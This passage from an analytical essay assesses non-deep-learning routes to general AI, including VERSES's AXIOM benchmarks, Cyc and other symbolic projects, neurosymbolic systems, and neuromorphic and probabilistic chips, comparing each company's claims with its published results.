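The first results, about a year after the letter, were in games. VERSES reported that Genius, its software for building agents, had beaten OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview at Mastermind, in which a player works out a hidden code from feedback on each guess. The game suits a system that keeps track of probabilities, but it doesn't require a new kind of AI. In 1977 the computer scientist Donald Knuth published a simple procedure that solves the standard version in at most five guesses. Beating a language model at Mastermind therefore shows only that a specialized tool can outperform a general one at a task that suits it.

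Atari was a better test, because other researchers had chosen the games. In the Atari 100k challenge, an agent gets 100,000 steps of practice, roughly two hours of human play. The original challenge covers 26 games, according to Jotup's *VERSES Challenges AI Industry with Benchmark Tests*. VERSES aimed to match the best systems with only 10,000 steps.

VERSES AI's *Mastering Atari Games with Natural Intelligence*, from January 2025, showed results for three games. In one run of Pong, Genius lost its first four games 20–0, 20–0, 20–1 and 20–10, and was leading the fifth 15–14 when its training steps ran out. In a sample game after training, it beat the computer 20–6. It also won a sample match at Boxing and got a chicken across the road 17 times in Freeway, where IRIS, a transformer-based rival, never got across. Genius's model had 350,000 parameters, and IRIS had 8 million.

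VERSES itself trained only one rival, IRIS, which it chose because it was the quickest to set up. For the two strongest systems, BBF and EfficientZero, it used published scores from the full 100,000 steps. The Pong chart compared the highest scores each system could reach, and most of the other results came from sample games. VERSES called the findings preliminary and promised more games, outside validation and a full paper. But three Atari games are too few to support its claim, in the same post, that it had an approach to general machine intelligence that was "markedly better, faster, and cheaper" than transformers and reinforcement learning, even in combination.

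### AXIOM

In May 2025, researchers from VERSES and several universities published a method in detail. *AXIOM* (2025) presents an agent with no neural network, so AXIOM clearly falls outside deep learning. It has four components, each of which sorts data into clusters:

- **Objects.** The first component assigns each pixel to an object, based on its color and position.
- **Types.** The second groups objects that look alike, so that what the agent learns about one ball applies to every ball.
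- **Motions.** The third keeps a shared list of simple movements, such as falling or sliding.
- **Interactions.** The fourth predicts which movement comes next, and what reward follows, from the agent's action and the nearest object.

AXIOM starts small and adds a cluster whenever none of the existing ones explains a new observation well enough. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge clusters. For example, after missing the ball at a few points along the bottom of the screen, it can merge these events into the general rule that missing the ball is bad.

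The team tested its system on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten simple games it had created for the purpose. It compared the system with BBF, which learns directly which actions lead to reward, and Google DeepMind's DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and practices inside it. The table gives total reward over 10,000 steps, averaged across ten runs, with higher scores being better.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
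|--|--|--|--|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM came first in six games, tied for first in two and came last in Cross and Drive. The paper's text nevertheless describes it as equal or better in every game. That is hard to defend for Drive, where it scored 12 points below BBF. That gap is about five times the standard error, much more than chance would normally produce. AXIOM did win Gold and Hunt by very large margins, with at most 1.6 million parameters, against 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

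The games suited AXIOM unusually well. VERSES AI explained that Gameworld has three regularities: distinct objects, infrequent interactions and motion that is roughly linear over short stretches. AXIOM assumes all three from the start, while its rivals have to discover them. VERSES anticipated this objection, arguing that it had published the regularities and that any agent could exploit them. But BBF and DreamerV3 ran with largely standard settings, and neither had such knowledge built in. Both kept improving after 10,000 steps on the games where they had initially done no better than chance. The results show that the right assumptions greatly speed up learning, but not what happens when an agent has to find them for itself. The paper leaves that question, and tests on Atari games, to future work.

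The paper's ablations also suggest that most of AXIOM's advantage in these tests came from its built-in view of objects and its ability to generalize, and little from curiosity. Without merging, the score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. Without the information term, which makes an active-inference agent curious, the average score rose in eight of the ten games, though several of the differences were small.

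The publicity claimed more than the paper did. GuruFocus' *VERSES® Digital Brain Beats Google's Top AI At "Gameworld 10k" Atari Challenge* (2025) relayed the company's claims that AXIOM played 60% better than DreamerV3 and ran 39 times faster, and reported that the firm Soothsayer Analytics had validated the results. Despite the headline, none of the games came from Atari. In the paper's timings, which cover both learning and planning, AXIOM was about two to four times as fast as DreamerV3 per step, and slower than BBF. The rest of the 39-fold figure presumably comes from AXIOM needing fewer steps.

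François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, gave the work its most prominent endorsement. He told *WIRED* that its general goals and some of its features matched what he saw as the most important problems on the way to general AI, according to TipRanks. He also called it "very original" and wanted more people to explore ideas other than large language models. He was praising the direction of the research, and the quoted remarks don't assess AXIOM's results. VERSES AI's *VERSES® "Digital Brain" Featured in WIRED and Popular Mechanics* (2025) summarized the coverage under the heading "A 'very original' path to AGI".

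### The end of VERSES's AI work

VERSES's product had become much more modest than its letter. When the company launched Genius commercially in April 2025, it aimed the software at data scientists who needed to make predictions from uncertain business data. Few customers paid for it. The company's finances appear in VERSES AI's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2025) and VERSES AI's *Form 10-Q* (2025):

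| Period | Revenue | Net loss |
|--|--|--|
| Year to March 2024 | $1.97 million | $52.1 million |
| Year to March 2025 | $0.16 million | $43.0 million |
| Nine months to December 2025 | $0.82 million | $25.0 million |

Over these 33 months, VERSES lost about $41 for every dollar of revenue. A single software contract, which ended in August 2024, supplied $1.75 million of the first year's sales. That year the company spent $7.0 million on investor relations and marketing and $12.0 million on research and development. VERSES AI's *Financial Statements* (2024) originally put the year's loss at $46.6 million and included a warning from the auditors of doubts about the company's survival. At the end of December 2025, VERSES had $67,954 in cash and owed $15.5 million, including $9.6 million set aside for a legal claim.

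René and his co-founder Dan Mapes resigned in February 2026, for what VERSES AI called personal reasons. The interim chief executive, David Scott, planned to start earning money from financial services. On June 18, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it was ending all its AI research and operations. Scott said the company had tried and failed to raise money, merge or sell assets. Friston resigned, as did the president and the chief technology officer, who had disagreed with the board over matters including unpaid wages.

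VERSES ran out of money before anyone tested active inference on broad tasks, so its closure doesn't prove that the theory is wrong. But the company had claimed that its agents often surpassed the best deep learning, and two and a half years later its supporting evidence was limited to a handful of simple games. The claim belongs under *abandoned*, although AXIOM's code remains public, so others can continue the work.

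### A shared pattern

All three companies made a broad claim, succeeded at a small task and retreated to a niche, and in each case the broad claim came first. Hawkins published his theory of intelligence before Numenta existed. Vicarious had investors for its plan to reach human-level AI before it demonstrated its CAPTCHA solver, and VERSES wrote to OpenAI more than a year before its Atari results.

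The companies then chose tasks that suited their existing theories. Letters have clear outlines, which RCN represents explicitly. Streams of server data are sequences, which HTM was built to predict, and the objects in Gameworld move in the simple ways that AXIOM assumes. Success on such a task is evidence that a method works under favorable conditions, but only weak evidence that it works without them. VERSES came closest to a broader test with Atari, but covered only three of the 26 games.

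A company's move into a niche is less informative about its theory, because the company needs revenue whether or not the theory is correct. The results also varied. Vicarious's robotics business found a buyer, while VERSES's move into finance lasted four months. Numenta fits the pattern least well because it separated its research from its commercial products, and the research continued under a nonprofit.

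## What became of the attempts to revive symbolic AI?

Symbolic AI, which relies on hand-written rules, never produced a general system to match deep learning. Deep-learning systems now use parts of it when they write and run programs or submit mathematical proofs to automatic checkers. Projects that promised a separate symbolic route fared worse. Cyc, the largest, became business software. Uber acquired Geometric Intelligence, which had not published its method. Two newer laboratories, Symbolica and Ndea, have not yet shown that their methods work.

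### Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down common sense. He thought programs failed because they lacked knowledge too obvious for any book to state, such as the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading, and eventually by running its own experiments.

Cyc's staff found facts to record by looking for places where an author had relied on the reader's common sense. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse led into a barn while "its head" is still wet. Readers know that the head belongs to the horse, and that if the sentence mentioned a wet roof instead, the roof would belong to the barn. The staff would then record that animals have heads, that barns have roofs, and that two horses never share a head.

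Cyc answers questions by chaining such rules together. Suppose a woman sees her daughter take her first step, and someone asks whether the woman is smiling:

1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so the woman loves her daughter.
2. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
3. People are happy when they learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
4. Happy people smile, so the woman is probably smiling.

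Formally, Cyc assumes that she is not smiling and combines rules until it reaches a contradiction. The rules hold by default but can have exceptions, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. But a user can inspect every step, which Lenat and Marcus considered a major advantage over LLMs.

Lenat's team built more than 1,100 specialized reasoners for Cyc because a general theorem prover, which searches for any valid chain of rules, is too slow to be useful with tens of millions of rules to choose from. One of these reasoners stores chains of locations in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without working through every place in between. The team kept the general prover as a last resort until they noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. They switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes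 ran a little faster.

Lenat's forecasts slipped repeatedly. In 1990 he expected Cyc to begin learning by reading in about 1995. In 2001 he expected it to hold 100 million facts and rules by 2007, roughly as many as he thought a typical person knows. It held about 24.5 million in 2017. The total eventually reached about 30 million, after 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million in spending (nearly $7 per entry), according to *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025).

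Outsiders could inspect only part of Cyc. Lenat described its logical language and general design in a 1989 textbook, and his company, Cycorp, offered a free extract called OpenCyc from 2002 to 2017. The last version of OpenCyc contained about two million facts, most of them simple classifications. Researchers could also get a larger version for some years, but Cycorp never published the code for its reasoners. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) notes that outsiders can't easily judge the extent of Cyc's knowledge, and suggests that keeping Cyc closed may have limited its influence. Cyc's disclosure therefore counts as *small-scale method*.

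In 2016 Lenat declared the general part of the work on Cyc essentially done, and a new company, Lucid, set out to sell the system. Lucid was developing a personal assistant and helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). Cycorp now markets Cyc to businesses for uses such as hospital operations and supply chains. Cyc did not become the general AI that was claimed, but it is *useful in a niche*.

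*Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, concludes that Cyc mostly highlighted the limits of symbolic AI. Lenat's premise that AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world has held up better than his method of having people enter it. Wolfram (2023) fully agreed with the premise in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*. LLMs have such knowledge, but they absorb it from text. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) still calls for a new shared store of common-sense knowledge, while acknowledging great progress on tasks Lenat had intended for Cyc, including translation and understanding speech.

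Japan's Fifth Generation project worked in public and also missed its aims, so secrecy does not explain the failure of symbolic AI as a whole. The government launched the project in 1982 to build computers that reasoned by logic. It alarmed American companies so much that they formed the research consortium where Cyc began. According to a June 1992 *New York Times* report reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the project was winding down after spending $400 million. It had trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands, but had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, but nobody turned it into a general AI.

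### Geometric Intelligence

Gary Marcus co-founded Geometric Intelligence in 2014 with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani and two others. The company promised software that would learn, as children do, from far less data than deep learning needs. This was a narrower claim than Lenat's because it concerned only one missing ingredient of general AI.

In 2016 Marcus presented charts in which his company's software, XProp, learned to recognize images from fewer examples than deep learning required. The company ran the tests itself and published no description of XProp, so its disclosure never went beyond *results only*. Outsiders can't tell how much of the method was symbolic, although Marcus had long argued for combining neural networks with symbols.

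Uber bought the company in December 2016 for an undisclosed price and made its team of about 15 people the core of Uber AI Labs. Marcus left the following March. The lab went on to publish a lot of research, much of it on training neural networks by simulated evolution, and released Pyro, a programming language for probabilistic models that runs on a standard deep-learning library, but XProp did not reappear. When Uber closed the lab in 2020, co-founder Kenneth Stanley joined OpenAI and Ghahramani went to Google. The claim belongs under *abandoned*, though nobody outside the company had the chance to refute it.

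### How program synthesis works

Symbolica and Ndea have both bet on *program synthesis*, in which a computer searches for a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. A small puzzle shows how this differs from what a neural network does on its own:

| | Input | Output |
|--|--|--|
| Example 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 4, 6 |
| Example 2 | 5, 1, 4 | 2, 8, 10 |
| Test | 7, 2, 9, 6 | ? |

Suppose the computer has four operations: reverse the list, sort it from smallest to largest, double every number, and drop the first number. It first tries the four one-step programs, but none of them turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 4, 6. It then tries all 16 two-step programs. Four of them fit the first example, because reversing and sorting have the same effect on that list, and doubling can come before or after either one.

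The second example rules out reversing, which would give 8, 2, 10. Only sorting and doubling remain, in either order. Applied to the test, they give 4, 12, 14, 18.

The search produces an explicit rule that a person can read. The computer has checked the rule exactly against both examples, and the rule will work just as well on a list of a thousand numbers. A neural network that answers directly computes an output from its weights, and may be right without producing a rule that someone could check separately. The two examples eliminate every program that contradicts them, but they do not guarantee that the rule found is the intended one.

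The weakness of program search is the number of possible programs. With four operations there are about a million programs of ten steps, and with 100 operations there are 10^20. The same problem defeated Cyc's general theorem prover. Deep learning can help by predicting which operations to try. If a network narrowed 100 choices to three at each step, only 59,049 programs of ten steps would remain. The search would then be fast, but it would miss the solution if the network discarded a necessary operation.

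### Symbolica

Symbolica, founded in 2022, has raised more than $30 million from investors including Khosla Ventures and General Catalyst. It bases its design on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures combine. For example, a designer might require a network to give the same result whether it processes a list whole or splits it in half and combines the answers. Building in such rules could spare the network from learning them. In a 2024 position paper, Symbolica's researchers and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that category theory could describe every neural network design, but they reported no tests of a new model.

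Symbolica's larger goal is a general program-synthesis engine built on what it calls, in *Neural + Symbolic*, a "proprietary non-LLM categorical architecture". The company admits there that it has not solved the problem and may not succeed, which is more candid than most claims about undisclosed methods.

The systems Symbolica has tested in public are built on other companies' LLMs. Its open-source framework, Agentica, lets a model write Python code, run it, keep the results in memory and hand parts of a problem to copies of itself. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) used Agentica on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The model proposes a program, runs it on the examples and revises it if the output is wrong. The agent for these tests was only 350 lines of code.

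| Model | Score alone | Score with Agentica | Cost per puzzle, alone | Cost per puzzle, with Agentica |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | $1.37 | $10.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.81% | 70.27% | $2.05 | $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | $3.81 | $6.94 |

Without Agentica, GPT-5.2's score covers 107 of the 120 puzzles, and on the full set it was 53.33%. Agentica raised every score, but the choice of model mattered more. Replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 inside Agentica added about 36 points, while adding Agentica to Opus 4.6 added about six. The comparison is rough because the two Opus runs used somewhat different settings. Agentica also cost more in every case, and some of the gain might have come from the extra computation.

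A month later, Agentica running Opus 4.6 scored 36.08% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, compared with about 0.25% for the model alone, according to Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The score was unverified and came from the 25 public games. A commenter in *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, an online discussion of the result, quoted the benchmark's paper as calling the public set "materially easier" than the private one. The comparison is also out of date, since ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers a much newer model in a standard setup that lets it carry notes forward.

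None of these results tests Symbolica's non-LLM architecture. In August 2026 the company's home page, *Intelligence, Redefined*, still described a symbolic reasoning engine as the goal and offered Agentica as the product. There is some published theory but no public results for the architecture, so Symbolica's claim about it is *unresolved*.

### Ndea

François Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, announced Ndea in January 2025. They plan to reach general AI through program synthesis, with deep learning guiding the search for programs. Chollet has described a system that would build a library of reusable program parts, so that solving one problem would make later ones easier. He set an early goal of solving his own ARC puzzles with a system that starts with no information about them.

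Ndea's general idea is public, but the details needed to make it work are not, including how the network learns to guide the search and how the system decides which program parts to keep. Ndea released no system or benchmark score in its first year, and none of the leading general AI systems of December 2026 comes from it. Ndea's claim is *unresolved*. Even if it succeeded, it would not break completely with deep learning, because Chollet's plan depends on a trained network.

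Other groups have made progress with a simpler version of the idea. ARC Prize (2025), the organization that Chollet and Knoop set up to run the ARC competition, named "refinement loops" as the year's main development. In these loops, a system repeatedly proposes a solution, checks it and improves it. Several of these systems are open source.

### Have neurosymbolic systems vindicated the skeptics?

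Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic parts such as search, programs or proof checkers. Lenat and Marcus argued in 2023 that any trustworthy general AI would need such a combination. In February 2025 Marcus wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that "pure scaling" (adding more data and computing power) had failed to produce general AI. That July he wrote that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI, since both relied on running code.

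Ablations provide the best evidence for his view. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, combined a small language model with a symbolic program that derives geometric facts. On 30 olympiad problems, the symbolic program solved 14 by itself, the combination solved 25, and GPT-4 solved none. The Go program AlphaGo Zero was far stronger when it used its network to search ahead than when it simply played the network's preferred move. In both systems, the symbolic part did work that the network could not do as well alone.

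The main reply is that the symbolic parts are tools controlled by a deep-learning model. An engineer who solves a scheduling problem by writing a program gets credit for the solution. By the same reasoning, an LLM would deserve credit for the Python programs it writes inside Agentica. Symbolica's scores support this, since they depended heavily on the choice of model. The reply works less well for AlphaGeometry, because its symbolic program solved nearly half the problems without any neural network, which is more than one would expect of a mere tool.

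The two sides partly disagree about what the skeptics predicted. If they predicted that symbolic tools would make neural networks more reliable, they were right. Lenat made the stronger prediction that machines would need people to write down common sense for them, and LLMs have done without that. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker, which is evidence that networks can reason without symbolic tools.

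### Proofs checked by Lean

Mathematics in 2026 offers a clearer test because the symbolic part has a precisely defined job. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A small program at its core checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Checking a finished proof is usually far easier than searching for one, as Cyc's general theorem prover had to, so Lean can be fast where Cyc's prover timed out.

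In November 2026, a system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. An unreleased Anthropic deep-learning model found the proof, and the proof assistant Lean certified it, providing a guarantee that a neural network cannot give about its own output. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote that human experts had also worked through the proof and understood it.

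Models also write proofs without such a guarantee. The Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean, reported in November that only about 45% of the mathematics manuscripts OpenAI posted in October came with computer-checkable proof code. This supports the view of Lean as a tool but doesn't settle the matter, because proof checkers can also contribute during training. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, learned by attempting large numbers of problems and reinforcing the attempts that Lean accepted. A full ablation would have to remove the checker from both training and the final run.

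Marcus was therefore right about the value of combining symbolic methods with deep learning, at least where a program can check the answer. He had noted in 2025 that checkable answers made mathematics and coding unusually favorable, and he doubted that success there would carry over to open-ended problems. Success in mathematics cannot resolve that doubt. It also does not make symbolic AI a rival route to general AI, because deep-learning models produce the proofs, so the outcome for symbolic methods is best described as *absorbed*.

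The methods that developers adopted were also public. Lean is open source, anyone can run Python, and researchers published the search techniques behind AlphaGo Zero. The owners of Cyc's reasoners, XProp and Symbolica's categorical architecture kept these methods private, and none of them played any known part in these results.

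## Did brain-like and other unusual chips open a new route?

Unusual chips have not yet opened a route to general AI. The ones that work mostly run deep learning or closely related methods, sometimes with less energy. The largest claimed savings come from simulations and projections rather than complete machines. These chips could still matter a great deal, because one that made known methods a thousand times cheaper would change who could afford to build general AI, even if the methods stayed the same.

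### How a neuromorphic chip works

A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for deep learning, keeps most of a model's weights in memory outside its arithmetic circuits and has to fetch them repeatedly. Moving a number can take far more energy than calculating with it. *STEP* (2025), an evaluation of pulse-based image models, assumes 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one multiplication and addition, and 3.12 picojoules for each bit read from a 16-megabyte cache. At that rate, fetching a 32-bit number takes about 100 picojoules, more than 20 times the energy of the multiplication and addition.

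A *neuromorphic chip* resembles the brain in two ways. Its memory is split into small pieces, each placed beside the circuits that need it, and its artificial neurons communicate by brief pulses. Each neuron adds up its inputs, loses a little of the total at every time step, and sends a pulse only when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, the neuron keeps 90% of its total at each step, and each step brings an input of 0.4. The total rises from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, and the neuron then sends a pulse and resets. Until then, it sends nothing for other neurons to process.

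This saves energy when most neurons stay quiet, as they might in a sensor monitoring an empty corridor. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) cites reductions of up to a thousandfold. But the advantage disappears quickly as activity rises, because every pulse makes the chip read a weight again. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared pulse networks with ordinary low-precision networks able to represent the same values. In a typical case with five time steps, the pulse network used less energy only if fewer than 5.7% of its neurons fired per step.

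Pulses also make training harder. Deep learning improves a network by slightly changing its weights, but a slight change usually doesn't affect whether a pulsing neuron fires. Researchers work around this with *surrogate gradients*, which treat the abrupt threshold as a smooth slope during training. Memory use still grows with the number of time steps, and the steps depend on one another, which makes poor use of GPUs. Converting a trained conventional network into a pulsing one avoids much of this, but *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that existing conversion methods need many time steps to perform well.

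### TrueNorth and Loihi

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started its SyNAPSE program in 2008 and gave IBM about $53 million over six years. IBM's long-term goal was a system with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections that would use one kilowatt and fit in two liters. The TrueNorth chip, which IBM presented in *Science* in 2014, had one million neurons and 256 million connections. A working chip drew a measured 63 milliwatts while detecting people and vehicles in video. Reaching 100 trillion connections would have taken nearly 400,000 of these chips and about 25 kilowatts.

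TrueNorth did not bring a new way of learning. In 2016, IBM researchers trained networks on ordinary computers with the standard deep-learning algorithm, adapted to the chip's limits, and then loaded them onto TrueNorth. The networks came close to the best accuracy at the time on eight image and speech datasets. IBM's next major design, NorthPole, kept the memory beside the computing circuits but dropped the pulses. IBM reported in 2023 that NorthPole ran a common image-recognition network 25 times as energy-efficiently as a GPU made with a comparable manufacturing process. The pulses, the more brain-like of the two features, were evidently not essential to saving a lot of energy.

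Intel introduced its Loihi research chip in 2017 and Loihi 2 in 2021. The largest Loihi system, Hala Point, went to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. It links 1,152 chips, has more than a billion neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. Intel compared its neuron count to an owl brain's, but the count doesn't measure what a network has learned to do. Loihi is *useful in a niche*, mainly for research on sensing and optimization.

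### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram started Blue Brain in Switzerland in 2005 to copy the brain itself, and said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 his team published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, compared with about 86 billion neurons in a human brain. The Swiss government gave Blue Brain roughly 20 million francs a year in the project's later years. It closed at the end of 2024 without having simulated a whole mouse brain in comparable detail.

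The European Union chose Markram's larger Human Brain Project as a flagship in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1.2 billion from all sources. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its narrow aims and its management. A mediation committee largely agreed in 2015. It found that the project's leaders and the European Commission had overstated what the project could achieve, and that this had damaged the project's scientific credibility. The committee also called for new governance. The project then replaced its leadership and concentrated on shared tools for brain research, including two large neuromorphic machines in Manchester and Heidelberg.

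The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about €607 million. It produced useful brain atlases and software but did not simulate a human brain, so that goal counts as *abandoned*. Even a successful simulation would not automatically have been a general AI, because a model of brain tissue also needs a body or another source of experience to learn from.

### How a twelvefold saving became less than twofold

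Efficiency claims can depend heavily on what engineers count, as with a language model adapted for Loihi 2. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a 370-million-parameter model that avoids most multiplications. They ran one of its 24 blocks on a single chip, measured the power, and estimated that the full model would use 59 millijoules per generated token. A transformer of similar size used 719 millijoules per token in its best result on a small NVIDIA GPU.

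They then built all 24 blocks on 24 chips and measured again. Signals now had to travel between chips, which the first estimate had ignored, and the model ran more slowly. Energy use rose to 405 millijoules per token.

The 24 chips did not run the layers that turn words into numbers and back. Abreu and colleagues expected the output layer to need seven more chips. If each of those used as much energy as the first 24 did on average, the total would be about 523 millijoules.

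| What the Loihi 2 figure includes | Energy per token | Advantage over the GPU |
|--|--|--|
| One block, scaled up to 24 by calculation | 59 mJ | 12.2 times |
| All 24 blocks, measured | 405 mJ | 1.8 times |
| All 24 blocks plus an estimate for the output layer | about 523 mJ | 1.4 times |

The comparison also favored Loihi 2 because the GPU ran its model with 16-bit numbers, while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights. Lower precision would probably have reduced the GPU's energy use as well. The models also differed in capability. A GPU version of the Loihi 2 model averaged about 40% on six language tests, against 51% for Qwen2-500M, one of the two transformers on the small GPU. Abreu and colleagues attributed that gap largely to training, and they expected further engineering to bring the measured figure closer to 59 millijoules. Loihi 2 did save energy when measured, but much less than the first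 estimate suggested.

*STEP* found the same sensitivity when it compared the calculated energy use of image models. A pulse-based transformer needed 17.16 millijoules, and an ordinary one needed 43.16, about 2.5 times as much. But an ordinary transformer with low-precision numbers needed only 16.51. The pulse-based model used less energy than the low-precision one for arithmetic but more for memory access, because each neuron must store and update its running total at every time step.

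### Pulse-based language models

The fairest way to test pulses is to give different designs the same data and training compute. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) did this with a transformer, a recurrent network and a pulse-based version of that recurrent network. The table shows each design's text-prediction error at its best model size, where lower is better.

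| Training compute (FLOP) | Transformer | Recurrent network | Recurrent network with pulses |
|--|--|--|--|
| 3 × 10^17 | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 |
| 10^18 | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.482 |
| 3 × 10^18 | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.296 |
| 10^19 | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.061 |

With 10^19 FLOP, the pulse model did worse than the transformer had done with a tenth of the compute. About 0.16 of the gap came from the recurrent design, and this part stayed roughly constant as compute grew. The part due to pulses shrank from 0.34 to 0.23. At that rate, it would disappear at around 10^22 FLOP, which is far less than the largest training runs use, but nobody has tested the trend that far.

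Other pulse models trained from scratch are also small or undertrained. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) scaled its model to one billion parameters but trained it on only half a billion tokens of text, and the model averaged 31.9% on question-answering tasks. By comparison, Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-7B on 18 trillion tokens.

The larger pulse models generally start as ordinary ones. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5-7B into a model with forms of attention that need less computation. It scored 65.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 74.2% for the original. Most of that loss came from changing the attention, before the team added any pulses. In a separate evaluation, pulse coding and 8-bit weights together lowered the MMLU score from 67.5% to 65.5%. The team ran the model on GPUs and estimated that an idealized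 pulse chip would do the arithmetic with 43 times the energy efficiency of 16-bit calculations, but only 6.8 times that of 8-bit ones.

The next version did better. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *SpikingBrain2.0* that their five-billion-parameter model kept more than 95% of the average performance of Qwen3-4B, the model they converted it from. In simulation, a pulse-based chip design used a little over half the power of an 8-bit design.

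*Matterhorn* (2026) preserves the original model most closely. It recodes the internal signals of LLaMA models with up to 70 billion parameters as pulses, without retraining, and the output is identical to that of the 4-bit models it starts from. Only about 5% of the possible pulses occur at each step. Because the conversion reproduces the model exactly, it can't make the model more capable, only cheaper to run on hardware that takes advantage of the absence of pulses.

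### Four private claims

**Rain AI** set out in 2017 to build chips that calculated close to memory. The company claimed its chips could be 10,000 times as energy-efficient as GPUs for training, according to Ben's Bites' *OpenAI signed a secret letter to buy brain-like AI chips*. In 2019 OpenAI signed a nonbinding letter to buy $51 million worth of the chips when they became available. Sam Altman, who led OpenAI, had personally invested in Rain. In late 2023 Data Center Dynamics reported that Rain had told investors to expect the first shipments as early as October 2024.

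OpenAI never bought any chips, because the deal depended on a successful pilot, according to The Information. AIM Research's *Rain AI's Neuromorphic Vision Hits Financial Hurdles* reports that a $150 million funding round collapsed in 2025. Rain looked for a buyer but didn't find one. Nearly all its employees left, and OpenAI bought some of its patents. The 10,000-fold saving remained a projection, and the claim is *abandoned*.

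**Extropic** builds chips from *pbits*, circuits that use the electrical noise in transistors to flip randomly between 0 and 1. Each pbit's chance of being 1 depends on its neighbors:

P(1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ *w s*)),

where *b* is the pbit's own bias, *s* is the state of each neighbor and *w* is the strength of the connection. With no bias and two neighbors that are both 1, each connected with strength 1, the chance is about 88%. As the pbits keep flipping, the chip produces samples from a probability distribution that the connections define. Training adjusts the connections until the samples resemble, for example, pictures of clothes.

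Extropic's best-known claim, that its hardware could use about 10,000 times less energy than GPUs, comes from *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025). The team built and measured the random-number circuit, which behaved as expected. It simulated the rest of the machine on GPUs and tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing, according to The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*. Extropic's founder, Guillaume Verdon, has since given a more modest range of about 100 times for niche applications and up to 10,000 times in specific cases, according to Communications of the ACM's *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*.

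Extropic has shipped dozens of desktop kits built around a small prototype chip. It announced in *From One to One Billion* (2026) that it had completed the design of Z1, a chip with 269,568 pbits, and planned early access in 2027. Outsiders therefore can't yet check Z1's stated power use of less than one watt. Extropic (2026) has also signed a nonbinding letter with the US Commerce Department for up to $75 million, subject to milestones. It describes itself as being in the "foothills of thermodynamic general intelligence", but small images are very weak evidence for that. The claim is *unresolved*, with a published *small-scale method*.

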